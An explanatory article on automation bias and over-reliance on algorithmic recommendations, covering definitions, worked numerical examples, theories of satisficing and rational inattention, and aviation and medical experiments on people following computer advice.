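# Automation bias and over-reliance on algorithmic recommendations

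## What it means to rely too much on a recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output instead of seeking or weighing other available evidence. Psychologists began studying it in the 1990s by observing airline pilots who worked with computer advice. Researchers have since looked for it among doctors, judges, caseworkers, shoppers and people who talk to chatbots. All of these people use a recommender, a computer system that proposes, ranks or scores options for someone who can still choose otherwise.

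Suppose a driver has to get a lorry across a town by noon. A route planner lists three routes and marks the fastest, at 42 minutes, as "best". The driver selects it and sets off. The route runs under a bridge with 3.6 metres of clearance, and the lorry is 3.9 metres high. A plate on the dashboard gives the lorry's height, and the road atlas in the door pocket marks the bridge. The planner has not malfunctioned, because it ranks routes by travel time.

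The driver delegated the choice by letting the planner's output settle it. Delegation can be formal, as when a haulage firm orders its drivers to take the top route, or it can develop in practice, when drivers are free to choose another route but never do. It is often sensible, because people commonly stop searching once an option looks good enough (satisficing) and because checking takes time, effort or money, though here it would have taken perhaps ten seconds.

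*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, sorts the resulting mistakes into two types. A commission error happens when someone follows a wrong recommendation although available evidence contradicts it, as the driver did. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The driver would have made an omission error by driving into a flooded street because the planner showed no warning, when local radio had been announcing the flood all morning. Both definitions require other evidence to exist. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats this requirement as part of the concept. A pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction may show automation bias if visible instrument readings contradict it, but not if nothing does.

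Complacency means monitoring a system too little because it has usually worked. A driver whose route planner has been right on two hundred trips stops checking the atlas, and may come to no harm for years. Researchers long studied complacency and automation bias separately, until Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed them together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and offered one model for both. They found that complacency occurred when people had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention.

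Over-reliance is accepting a recommendation that is wrong or unfit for the case, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right and fits. The same driver under-relies if, annoyed about the bridge, they ignore a correct detour and spend an hour outside a closed tunnel. Older writing on automation uses the terms misuse and disuse, as Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) still do in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*.

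Both words describe behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two because people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. A driver can distrust the planner and follow it anyway, or think highly of it and still check. Both words also assume a ground truth, a known right answer to score the choice against. The bridge example has one, but a career question put to a chatbot usually doesn't, so the standard measures don't work there.

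### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

Suppose the firm's log shows that drivers took the planner's top route on 93 trips out of 100. They may have followed the planner blindly, or they might have picked the same roads without it because they know the town. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI (2025)* states the general rule that nobody can infer reliance from the outcome when a person's first answer already agrees with the advice.

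Counting how often people change their answer after seeing the advice excludes coincidental agreement, but it doesn't separate good changes from bad ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure whether reliance was appropriate. To do this, researchers need to know what the person would have chosen alone, what the system recommended, what the person finally chose and what was right. In 20 of the experiments, people therefore answered both before and after seeing the advice.

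Researchers have also tried having people answer before seeing the recommendation as a remedy for over-reliance, so experiments that use this procedure may find less over-reliance than ordinary use would produce. Few drivers, for example, write down a route before they open the planner. In addition, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, often on tasks in which they had no stake.

### One hundred cases

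In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no decisions with known answers, a person working alone gets 70 right and the recommender gets 85 right. The table groups the cases by whether the person's initial answer and the recommendation were right, and shows how many the person gets right after seeing the recommendation.

| Person alone | Recommendation | Cases | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 61 | 61 |
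| Wrong | Right | 24 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |
| All cases | | 100 | 84 |

The recommender is wrong in 15 of 100 cases. In nine of those 15, the person alone would have been right, but the person follows the bad recommendation in six of the nine. The over-reliance rate is therefore 6 in 9, or 67%. The recommender is right in the other 85 cases, including 24 where the person alone would have been wrong. The person rejects the correct recommendation in four of those 24, so the under-reliance rate is 4 in 24, or 17%.

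The advice corrected 20 decisions and spoiled six, raising the score from 70 to 84. A person can thus gain a good deal from a recommender while following most of the mistakes they could have caught, because those are far fewer than the person's own mistakes. The pair still does slightly worse than the recommender alone, and someone who could tell every good recommendation from every bad one would have scored 94. Peh and colleagues report the same pattern across many experiments, where people with AI did better on average than people without it, but often worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

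The acceptance rate in this example is 93%. In 67 of the 93 agreements, the person already held the same view. In the other 26, the person changed their mind, and 20 of those changes were improvements.

Whether relying on the recommender helps overall depends on how often it is wrong. Each right recommendation adds an average of 0.24 correct decisions (20 in 85), and each wrong one removes 0.4 (6 in 15). If the person's habits stayed the same while the system got worse, the benefit would vanish once about 37 in 100 recommendations were wrong. This calculation also treats all errors as equal, although an error involving a low bridge is more serious than most.

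Skitka tested 80 students in a simple flight simulation. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges never were. Over 100 events, they responded correctly to 88.67 on average, against 83.68 for the students without an aid. But they also followed an average of 3.92 of the six directives that their gauges contradicted. When the aid failed to announce six events, they missed 2.44 of them on average, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment with medical students in which correct computer support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%.

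The six spoiled decisions are what medical researchers call negative consultations, cases in which a wrong recommendation replaces a person's correct judgment. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that a common DNA test requires. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts switched to the AI's side of 25%. The switch was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38, a negative consultation rate of about 7%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a longer analysis of the same experiment, compares this with rates of 6%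 to 11% in earlier medical studies.

By that count, the switches did slightly more harm than good. But the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentage on average with the AI, so whether it helped depends on the measure. The 7% is also uncertain, because nobody in the experiment judged the images twice without the AI. Estimates of this kind vary a lot between observers, and if one observer's estimates also drift over two weeks, the advice may not have caused some of the 38 reversals.

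The choice of denominator matters as much, because the same behaviour can produce very different rates. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assisted estimates, which gives the person in the table a rate of 6%. *AI, Take the Wheel (2026)*, a study of teams answering questions with AI help, divides by the cases in which people were initially right, which would make it 9%. Dividing by the cases in which the person was right and the advice wrong gives the 67% above. An older convention, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice, including the six cases in which the person would have been wrong anyway. That gives 12 in 15, or 80%.

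Published figures can therefore differ widely without contradicting each other, and a low one can be good news. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AI misled teams in only 1.7% of the cases they had right at first, while the teams missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped. When several AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer, though, the share of misled teams rose above 10%. Reporting only over-reliance would reward people for rejecting every recommendation, since someone who does that never over-relies. For this reason, Peh and colleagues want tests of AI use to score both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

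### Failing to look, and looking but deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. Weak automation bias is following the system without consulting contrary evidence within reach, as when a lorry driver follows a route planner into a low bridge without opening the atlas. Strong automation bias is following the system despite knowing that evidence, as when the driver sees the sign for 3.6 metres, knows the height of the lorry, and drives on in the belief that the planner must have allowed for it.

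The distinction matters for blame. Weak automation bias resembles ordinary negligence, since the driver who failed to check had a duty of care, had the means to check and ought to have known better. The driver who read the sign did check, but gave the planner's output more authority than the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues call this epistemic deference, and they object to it most where lives or basic interests are at stake. Such a driver can justify the decision only by saying that the system has usually been right, which is a reason to respect the system but does not address the evidence about this bridge. If an organisation keeps a person in the process to judge the case at hand, someone who defers in this way has not done the job. The remedies also differ, because telling people to look at the evidence does not help someone who has already looked.

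Neither charge applies unless the person could actually have used the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues count only information that someone with the expertise of the role could, with proper effort, recognise as contradictory. An atlas in the door pocket meets that test, but if the firm's schedule doesn't leave the driver ten seconds to open it, more of the fault lies with whoever wrote the schedule. They also exclude people who follow a system because they fear the consequences of going against it. A doctor who prescribes against the recommendations of NarxCare, a prescribing system, risks being labelled an "overprescriber" and even losing their licence, so compliance for those reasons is little evidence that the doctor trusts the system.

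Strong automation bias is arguably not a bias at all, since it seems rational for people to defer when they are unsure of themselves and know that the system is usually right. The hundred cases give this argument some support. The person and the recommender disagree in 33 of them, and the recommender is right in 24 of those. Someone who cannot tell good recommendations from bad would do best to follow every one, and would score 85 with an over-reliance rate of nine out of nine.

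Jovchevski and colleagues reply with the example of a loan officer who judges a small-business applicant creditworthy, but without much confidence. A scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system was trained on too few gig workers and that this applicant has the same kind of irregular income, but defers because the system has generally done well. Low confidence does not excuse deferring, because the officer had a specific reason to discount this score. The reply succeeds, though it makes the category narrower than a count of wrong switches would suggest. It also makes one of their own conditions look unnecessary. They call the decision biased if it proves incorrect, but the officer's mistake was ignoring a known flaw, and it would have been the same mistake if the applicant had later defaulted.

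Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2024 trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues as evidence that such people exist. Players first judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when encouraged to by advice labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice had no significant effect when labelled as coming from a human expert. The pathology experiment, which they also cite, is weaker evidence. The experts had formed their own view two weeks earlier and may not have remembered it, so a reversal does not show that anyone knowingly set contrary evidence aside.

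The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. It adds that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

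## From the 1950s: why people stop at a good enough option

The standard economic model of the early 1950s described a person who knows the options, can rank every outcome and calculate which option leads to the best one. A driver who takes a route planner's top suggestion without opening the atlas does none of this. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon objected that there was no evidence that people make such calculations, or could, when a choice is at all complex. He wanted a theory that fitted the information and computing power people actually have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he introduced the term "bounded rationality" for this idea in 1957.

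In Simon's account, people often examine options one at a time. They compare each option with an aspiration level, the threshold for being good enough, and take the first that passes. His example is a man who will accept $15,000 for his house. He would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but offers arrive one by one and he may have to answer each before he sees the next, so he accepts the first that is at least $15,000. Simon also tried the method on two chess positions. Sixteen moves could be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways, but he had to examine fewer than 100 because he was looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one.

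Simon suggested, as "a vague principle", that the aspiration level rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they don't. He also worked out that a perfectly rational seller would set each day's price at the amount he could expect to get by holding out, but doing this requires almost complete knowledge of future offers. A real seller starts high, watches the offers and adjusts. In a second paper, in 1956, Simon called this kind of behaviour satisficing and concluded that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not, in general, optimise.

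Simon based all this on common experience. When several options are good enough, a person's choice depends on which one they look at first, and Simon had no theory to predict the order in which people look. A recommender that ranks options largely determines that order, because most people start at the top of a list.

### Five hotels and a label

Suppose a woman needs a hotel for three nights, and a booking site lists five. The table shows the score out of 100 that she would give each hotel if she examined it properly without any label. Her aspiration level is 70. The site marks hotel A as "best", and she takes the label as a sign of quality worth five points.

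| Place in list | Hotel | Her own score | Score with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 66 | 71 |
| 2 | B | 58 | 58 |
| 3 | C | 74 | 74 |
| 4 | D | 85 | 85 |
| 5 | E | 62 | 62 |

She looks at A, scores it 71 and books it. She never sees D, which she would have liked far more. Without the label she would have rejected A and B and booked C, so the label lowers the score of the hotel she books by eight points. The order also leaves her worse off, because even without the label she would have stopped one place before D. If she had gone through the hotels in random order with no label, she would have been equally likely to book C or D, for an average score of 79.5 after looking at an average of two hotels.

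The same habit works very well for her if the site lists D first, because she then gets the best hotel after one look. Giving the label five points is also reasonable if hotels with that label have usually turned out better than they looked, but she can't tell from the list that A is an exception. Simon's moving threshold offers some protection. If earlier searches on the site had gone so smoothly that her aspiration level had risen to 75, A would fail even with its label, C would fail by one point, and she would reach D.

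### Formulas, broken legs and people who no longer practise

Accepting the first suggestion would be a worse habit if people generally judged better than formulas. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave strong reasons to doubt that they do, drawing on about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. In one early comparison, psychiatrists and an equation both predicted how patients would do after shock therapy. The equation did markedly better, although its inputs were the same sort of rough impressions that the psychiatrists used.

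By 1996, when Meehl wrote a new preface, there were 136 such studies from many fields. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes his estimate that no more than 5% of them favoured the clinician. In the rest, the formula did better or about as well. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, also concluded that the evidence he had in 1954 strongly favoured the formulas.

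In Meehl's best-known example, the clinician should clearly overrule the formula. The formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg, which the formula does not take into account. The encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* attributes the clarity of this case to two facts: anyone can establish with near certainty that the leg is broken, and a broken leg is closely tied to staying at home. Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely have facts like that, and so should rarely overrule a valid formula.

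The lorry driver's low bridge counts as a broken leg because two exact measurements settle the matter, whereas a vague feeling that the other road will be quicker does not. In the hundred hypothetical cases described earlier, someone who overruled the recommender at every disagreement would have lost all of its benefit. But Meehl's clinician already knows about the leg, so Meehl's advice does not settle how hard people should look for broken legs they don't yet know about. The driver got into trouble because he never checked for a low bridge.

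Looking also takes skill, and people may lose it. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) studied operators of industrial plants where computers had taken over the manual work. The operators' remaining job was to watch the automatic system and step in if it failed. She argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also step in when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Those who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who suddenly has to take over hasn't had that preparation.

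Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display on which little happened for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also argued that a person monitoring a computer has "an impossible task" if the computer was installed because it decides better and faster than a person. The monitor can't verify each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

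The hotel guest chooses not to look further, whereas Bainbridge's operator may no longer be able to check properly. Her evidence came mostly from process control and aviation, and people who make every decision with a recommender's help get more practice than people who only watch dials. But there are signs that recommender users lose skill too. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. They add that research on such effects is at an early stage.

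### When checking pays

Whether a recommendation is worth checking can be worked out from four quantities. Let p be the user's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, and let L be the loss from following a wrong one. Each check takes time and effort c, and corrects a wrong recommendation with probability r.

Someone who doesn't check expects to lose p × L. Someone who checks pays c, and still suffers the loss when the recommendation is wrong and the check fails to fix it, so they expect to lose c + p × (1 − r) × L. The second amount is smaller than the first when

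p × r × L > c.

Suppose a wrong route costs a haulage firm £200 (L), and a check costs £5 of staff time (c) and fixes 80% of errors (r). If the route-planning software is wrong 5% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × £200 = £8, more than its £5 cost. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, the average saving is £3.20 and the check isn't worth making. The break-even error rate is c ÷ (r × L), or about 3.1%.

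A more accurate recommender can therefore lead people to stop checking its recommendations. The table shows 1,000 trips before and after the firm replaces a planner that is wrong 5% of the time with one that is wrong 2% of the time.

| | Old planner, with checks | New planner, no checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 20 |
| Errors that checks fix | 40 | 0 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 20 |
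| Cost of checking | £5,000 | £0 |
| Losses from errors | £2,000 | £4,000 |
| Total cost | £7,000 | £4,000 |

The firm is £3,000 better off, yet twice as many lorries take a wrong route. That is a good result if the firm bears all the losses, but anyone else who bears them, such as drivers stuck behind a lorry at a bridge, was better off with the worse planner. A user who leaves such losses out of L will also stop checking too soon.

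The p in the rule is only the user's belief about how likely the planner is to be wrong. A user who starts with no idea how good the planner is might apply Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of an error after n correct recommendations in a row at 1 ÷ (n + 2). With the figures above, this user stops checking after 31 good routes. From then on they learn only about errors they notice without checking, such as a blocked road. They won't notice a route that wastes ten minutes, so p may keep falling when it shouldn't. An average error rate can also mislead. A planner that is wrong on 2% of all trips might be wrong on 10% of trips in tall lorries, and for those a check would save £16.

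The other terms can change too. If the staff get out of practice, as Bainbridge's operators did, and a check fixes only 40% of errors, checking the old planner saves £4, which is less than the £5 the check costs. The rule also leaves out the harm checking can do, since people who check sometimes reject a correct recommendation. If they rejected 2% of correct recommendations, again at a loss of £200 each, that would cost £3.80 per trip with the old planner. The £8 saving would shrink to £4.20, which is also less than the cost of the check.

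### Choosing how closely to look

In the rule above, a check is a single act that takes a fixed amount of effort. Economists have also built models of "rational inattention", in which people choose what to look at and how closely. In these models, removing more uncertainty takes more effort.

In a simple version, accepting a wrong recommendation is as bad as rejecting a right one. Suppose a mistake is three times as bad as the effort of removing one natural unit of uncertainty, which is about 1.44 bits. The best policy is then to accept the recommendation without checking it if the chance that it is wrong is below 1 ÷ (1 + e³), or about 4.7%. Above that level, the person should check just closely enough to bring the chance of a mistake down to 4.7%. As a recommender improves from 20% wrong to 5% wrong, the user checks less and less and the share of final mistakes stays at 4.7%, so the whole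 improvement goes into saved effort. Mistakes don't jump suddenly as they do in the haulage table, because attention fades gradually.

A satisficer and a rationally inattentive person may both book the first hotel on the list, but for different reasons. The inattentive person has weighed the likely benefit of looking further against the effort, which requires knowing the odds and the effort involved before looking. This person has no aspiration level, and the order of the list matters only if it carries information or makes some hotels easier to examine. Simon thought that people generally don't know how much effort this takes, so he wanted a simpler theory. A rationally inattentive person will also look harder when the stakes rise, whereas a satisficer will do so only if the higher stakes raise the aspiration level.

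Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt applied rational inattention to machine advice. In their model, a machine gives a person accurate but sometimes incomplete information that takes no effort to obtain, and the person decides how much effort to put into learning the rest. The machine always improves overall accuracy, but it can make one kind of error more common, such as false alarms. It can also make people think harder. With the numbers above, a doctor would ignore a 2% chance of disease, but if a machine reported a sign that raised the chance to 30%, the case would become worth some thought. The researchers found that people make this extra effort when they are most short of time or attention. Since the machine never reports anything false, the model can't explain why people follow advice that is wrong.

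### Whether failing to check is a mistake

The name "automation bias" implies that a person who follows the computer without checking has done something wrong. In 2000, Moray and Inagaki disputed the corresponding claim about complacency. They argued that missing a fault does not prove an operator was complacent, because even an ideal monitor with several instruments to watch will miss some faults. To show complacency, an observer has to work out how often an ideal monitor would have looked at the instrument and show that the operator looked less often.

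The haulage figures support them. With the new planner, the staff catch none of the 20 errors, which would be a terrible result in an experiment that counted missed errors. But checking every trip would have cost the firm £5,800 in checks and remaining losses, against £4,000 for not checking. The statistician Leonard Savage gave an example of the same problem in 1967, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of π could compute it, and a perfectly rational person would already know it, but computing it would be wasteful if the work cost more than the prize.

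Simon's successors offer a different defence of the person who doesn't check. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than 60 years of research and found that how well satisficing works depends on what people can know. Under what they call risk, where a person knows the options, the possible outcomes and the probabilities, satisficing usually does worse than calculating the best choice. It can do better than more complicated methods under uncertainty, where nobody can list everything that might happen, as when planning a picnic, and in problems such as chess, which have too many possibilities for anyone to compute.

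A haulage firm with records of 10,000 trips is close to a situation of risk. It can estimate p and L, and if checking would save more than it costs, a manager who orders no checks is wasting money. Nobody has such figures for a person who asks a new chatbot about a career move, so that person can't break a rule that depends on them. Artinger and colleagues would judge the person's habits by how well they do on new cases compared with other habits. This is a good defence of rules of thumb in general, but it doesn't show that never checking is a good one.

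The defence also fails in the case of the low bridge. Opening the atlas takes ten seconds of a driver's time, worth 5 pence at £18 an hour. If it has an 80% chance of preventing a £200 loss when the planner is wrong, it is worthwhile unless the planner is wrong less than once in 3,200 trips, and hitting a bridge costs much more than £200. The cost of checking also doesn't excuse a driver who has read the sign and drives on, because that driver already has the evidence.

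Laboratory studies are harder to judge. In Skitka's flight simulation, accurate gauges were in plain view, so checking took little more than a glance. But the students had little to lose from a mistake, so even a glance may not have seemed worthwhile to them. Unless researchers measure the effort of checking and the losses from mistakes separately, someone who thinks over-reliance is rational can always suppose that checking took enough effort to justify any lapse. A better test is to change the effort or the reward and see whether people change how much they check.

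### An experiment that made corrections more work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, did this with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, though the researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. All the workers had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect, and half of them also had to type in the right figure whenever the one shown was wrong.

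The workers who had to type made fewer corrections and let more wrong figures through. Bengio and colleagues cite this as evidence that people correct AI less when correcting takes effort, which is true, but they leave out that the same workers also changed fewer figures that were already right. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the workers who didn't have to type, and this small difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for the workers' characteristics and the time they took.

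Everyone had to look at the table to judge the figure, and the extra effort was the typing needed afterwards to correct it. Some workers may have noticed an error and let it pass to avoid the typing. Others may have suspected an error, looked for the right value and found that the AI's figure was correct, which would explain why needless corrections fell too. Beck and colleagues suggest having different people do the checking and the correcting, one of several designs that try to reduce the effort of disagreeing with a recommender.

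The researchers also offered half the workers a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. This is only weak evidence against rational inattention, which predicts that people look harder when accuracy pays, because the bonus was worth just 7.5 pence to the average worker, on top of £1.95 for the task.

Another variation was meant to change the workers' beliefs about the AI by making the first three figures all right for some workers and all wrong for others. If people revise their estimate of p as they go, the second group should have become more suspicious, but its suspicion grew little, if at all. Bengio and colleagues write that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later. This result counts against that as a general claim, although three tables are not much experience.

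Existing attitudes mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a low opinion of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. This may not hold elsewhere, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so a worker who rejected every figure without looking would have scored 57%. If a recommender is wrong 2% of the time, a suspicious worker can catch only two errors in every 100 cases and may wrongly reject some of the 98 correct recommendations.

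The size of r depended heavily on the kind of error. The workers caught 82% of the wrong figures that contained a spelling mistake, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. When they had to understand the reporting rules to spot the error, they caught only 31%. In the haulage example, a drop in r from 82% to 31% would raise the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile from about 3% to about 8%.

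## The 1990s: airline pilots and computer advice

By the early 1990s the aviation industry and its regulators thought the answer to human error, which investigators blamed for many accidents, was to give more of the work to computers. According to Skitka, reducing human error was the explicit goal of automated aids in many workplaces. In airliners, computers already flew the aircraft, navigated, calculated fuel-efficient paths and checked for faults.

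*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) describes how automation changed the pilot's job. Early airmail pilots found their way by following railway lines. Pilots of modern airliners spend most of their time looking at displays. These are very accurate as long as they agree with one another, so the main safeguard is to compare them. Investigators believe the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg in 1992 meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The flight computer was in a different mode, in which the same setting meant 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft hit a mountainside several miles short of the airport.

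### A poor route to San Antonio

Comparing sources of information is harder when a computer has already offered an answer. Layton, Smith and McCoy studied this in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994) with 30 pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The pilots used a computer tool to change a flight's route after take-off. One screen showed a map with the current weather and a forecast for an hour ahead. The other compared up to four routes by fuel, distance and arrival time, and gave details such as turbulence.

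Ten pilots used each of three versions:

- **Sketching:** The pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out the fuel, times and best altitudes.
- **On request:** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic:** The computer did all of this, and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. Its default limits were no turbulence and no rain.

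All the pilots worked through the same four problems. In the third, they were two minutes into a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered along the route. One storm directly ahead reached 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The automatic version suggested an eastern detour that ran between two large, severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are known to change quickly, and these two might have merged. The computer did not account for this because it treated the forecast as certain. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, the computer suggested a better route to the west.

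| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Planned routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| On request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. But the numbers were only four pilots and one, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time if the designs made no difference.

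The pilots' behavior before choosing is better evidence. Nine of the ten who received an automatic suggestion also planned a route in another direction, so they didn't accept the computer's route blindly. Several of them planned a western route but rejected it solely because the forecast showed moderate turbulence in its last third. They had no other route in mind, so they went back to the computer's eastern route without considering that the storms beside it might move. The computer had selected that route for having no forecast turbulence, so it was very unlikely to fail the same test. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

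The first problem shows more clearly how the tool affected what pilots looked at. A line of storms lay across a route from Oregon to Illinois, and all 30 pilots went north of it. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 accepted its suggestion, which passed close to the storms. Only two of the ten sketchers, who had to build their route one leg at a time, went that way, and six kept farther away. To choose the leg beside the storms, the sketchers zoomed in, saw how close one option came, and began to wonder whether the forecast might be wrong. Most of the other pilots judged the finished route on the national map. All ten sketchers displayed the airways, but only five of the ten pilots with the automatic version did.

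Layton and colleagues therefore thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation, because it doesn't describe how a design leads people to consider one question and overlook another. They had made a similar mistake themselves. Before the experiment, they predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they didn't notice that the prediction applied to the first problem.

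Planning by hand also led to mistakes. In the second problem, four of the ten sketchers went south around a storm and into headwinds, using about 3% more fuel and arriving about eight minutes later than they would have on the northern route. Three sketchers had not looked at the map of winds. On the way to San Antonio, one sketcher went east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Another found the poor eastern route without the computer's help. Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose. They warned that pilots might then overlook a better route that the computer had missed.

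The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan flights from the ground. According to *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, the researchers wanted to know when computer-generated plans helped or harmed the dispatchers' own planning, and how the plans changed their thinking.

### The false engine fire

Labels for these problems came into wide use anyway. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* distinguished the use of automation from its misuse (over-reliance), disuse (under-reliance) and abuse, which is automating a task without properly considering how this will affect the people who work with the system. The Strasbourg crash could count as misuse, because the crew relied on a setting they had not checked, or as abuse, because the designers let one setting mean two very different descents.

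In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator. According to Aviation Today, the flights ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During one flight, the alerting system gave a false engine fire message. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would help them recognise a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

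The pilots therefore broke a rule they endorsed. When they described their decisions, they also tended to "remember" signs they would have expected but that had not been there. They may have filled in the missing signs afterwards, or believed at the time that they had seen them. In either case, accident investigators cannot safely rely on a crew's sincere statement that they checked.

### Eighty students and one hundred events

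The study of airline pilots could not show how many mistakes the automation had caused, because it had no comparison group working without automation. Skitka's experiment, whose main results appear earlier, included such a group among its 80 students. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol inside a moving circle while they watched four gauges and a map. They pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had the computer aid.

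The table shows the average number of events the students handled correctly. Skitka does not report the unaided students' score on the six events where the aid was wrong, but it can be calculated by subtraction.

| What the aid did | Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Announced nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave the wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
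| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid thus added about 11 correct responses where it worked and removed about six where it failed. Skitka calls the improvement modest. The aided students missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for the unaided students, and followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Aviation Today quotes these three figures from the version published in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA also gives 65% as the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events, but the average in the same report works out to 59%.

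The scoring probably makes the harm look somewhat larger than it was. Pressing any button counted as noticing an unannounced event, whereas the 88 ordinary events required the right button. The unaided students scored 97% on the unannounced events and 82% on the ordinary ones, although without an aid they couldn't tell the two kinds apart. But both groups faced the same six unannounced events under the same scoring, so comparing their miss rates on those events (41% with the aid, 3% without) is still fair.

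Only one of the 39 aided students in the analysis followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nine followed all six. On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94% on both announcements and instructions. By the checking rule described earlier, that belief should have made them check more. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions did follow fewer of them. The strongest link was with responsibility. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

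### Partners, warnings and accountability

Skitka tested whether a second person would catch what the first one missed, using 144 students in 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. The "pilot" in each pair did the tracking and pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch for events and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

Across all the groups, crews missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time, so a pair would miss about 0.6 of the six. The partners did not provide an independent check. Both could rely on the same aid, and the co-pilot also had arithmetic to do.

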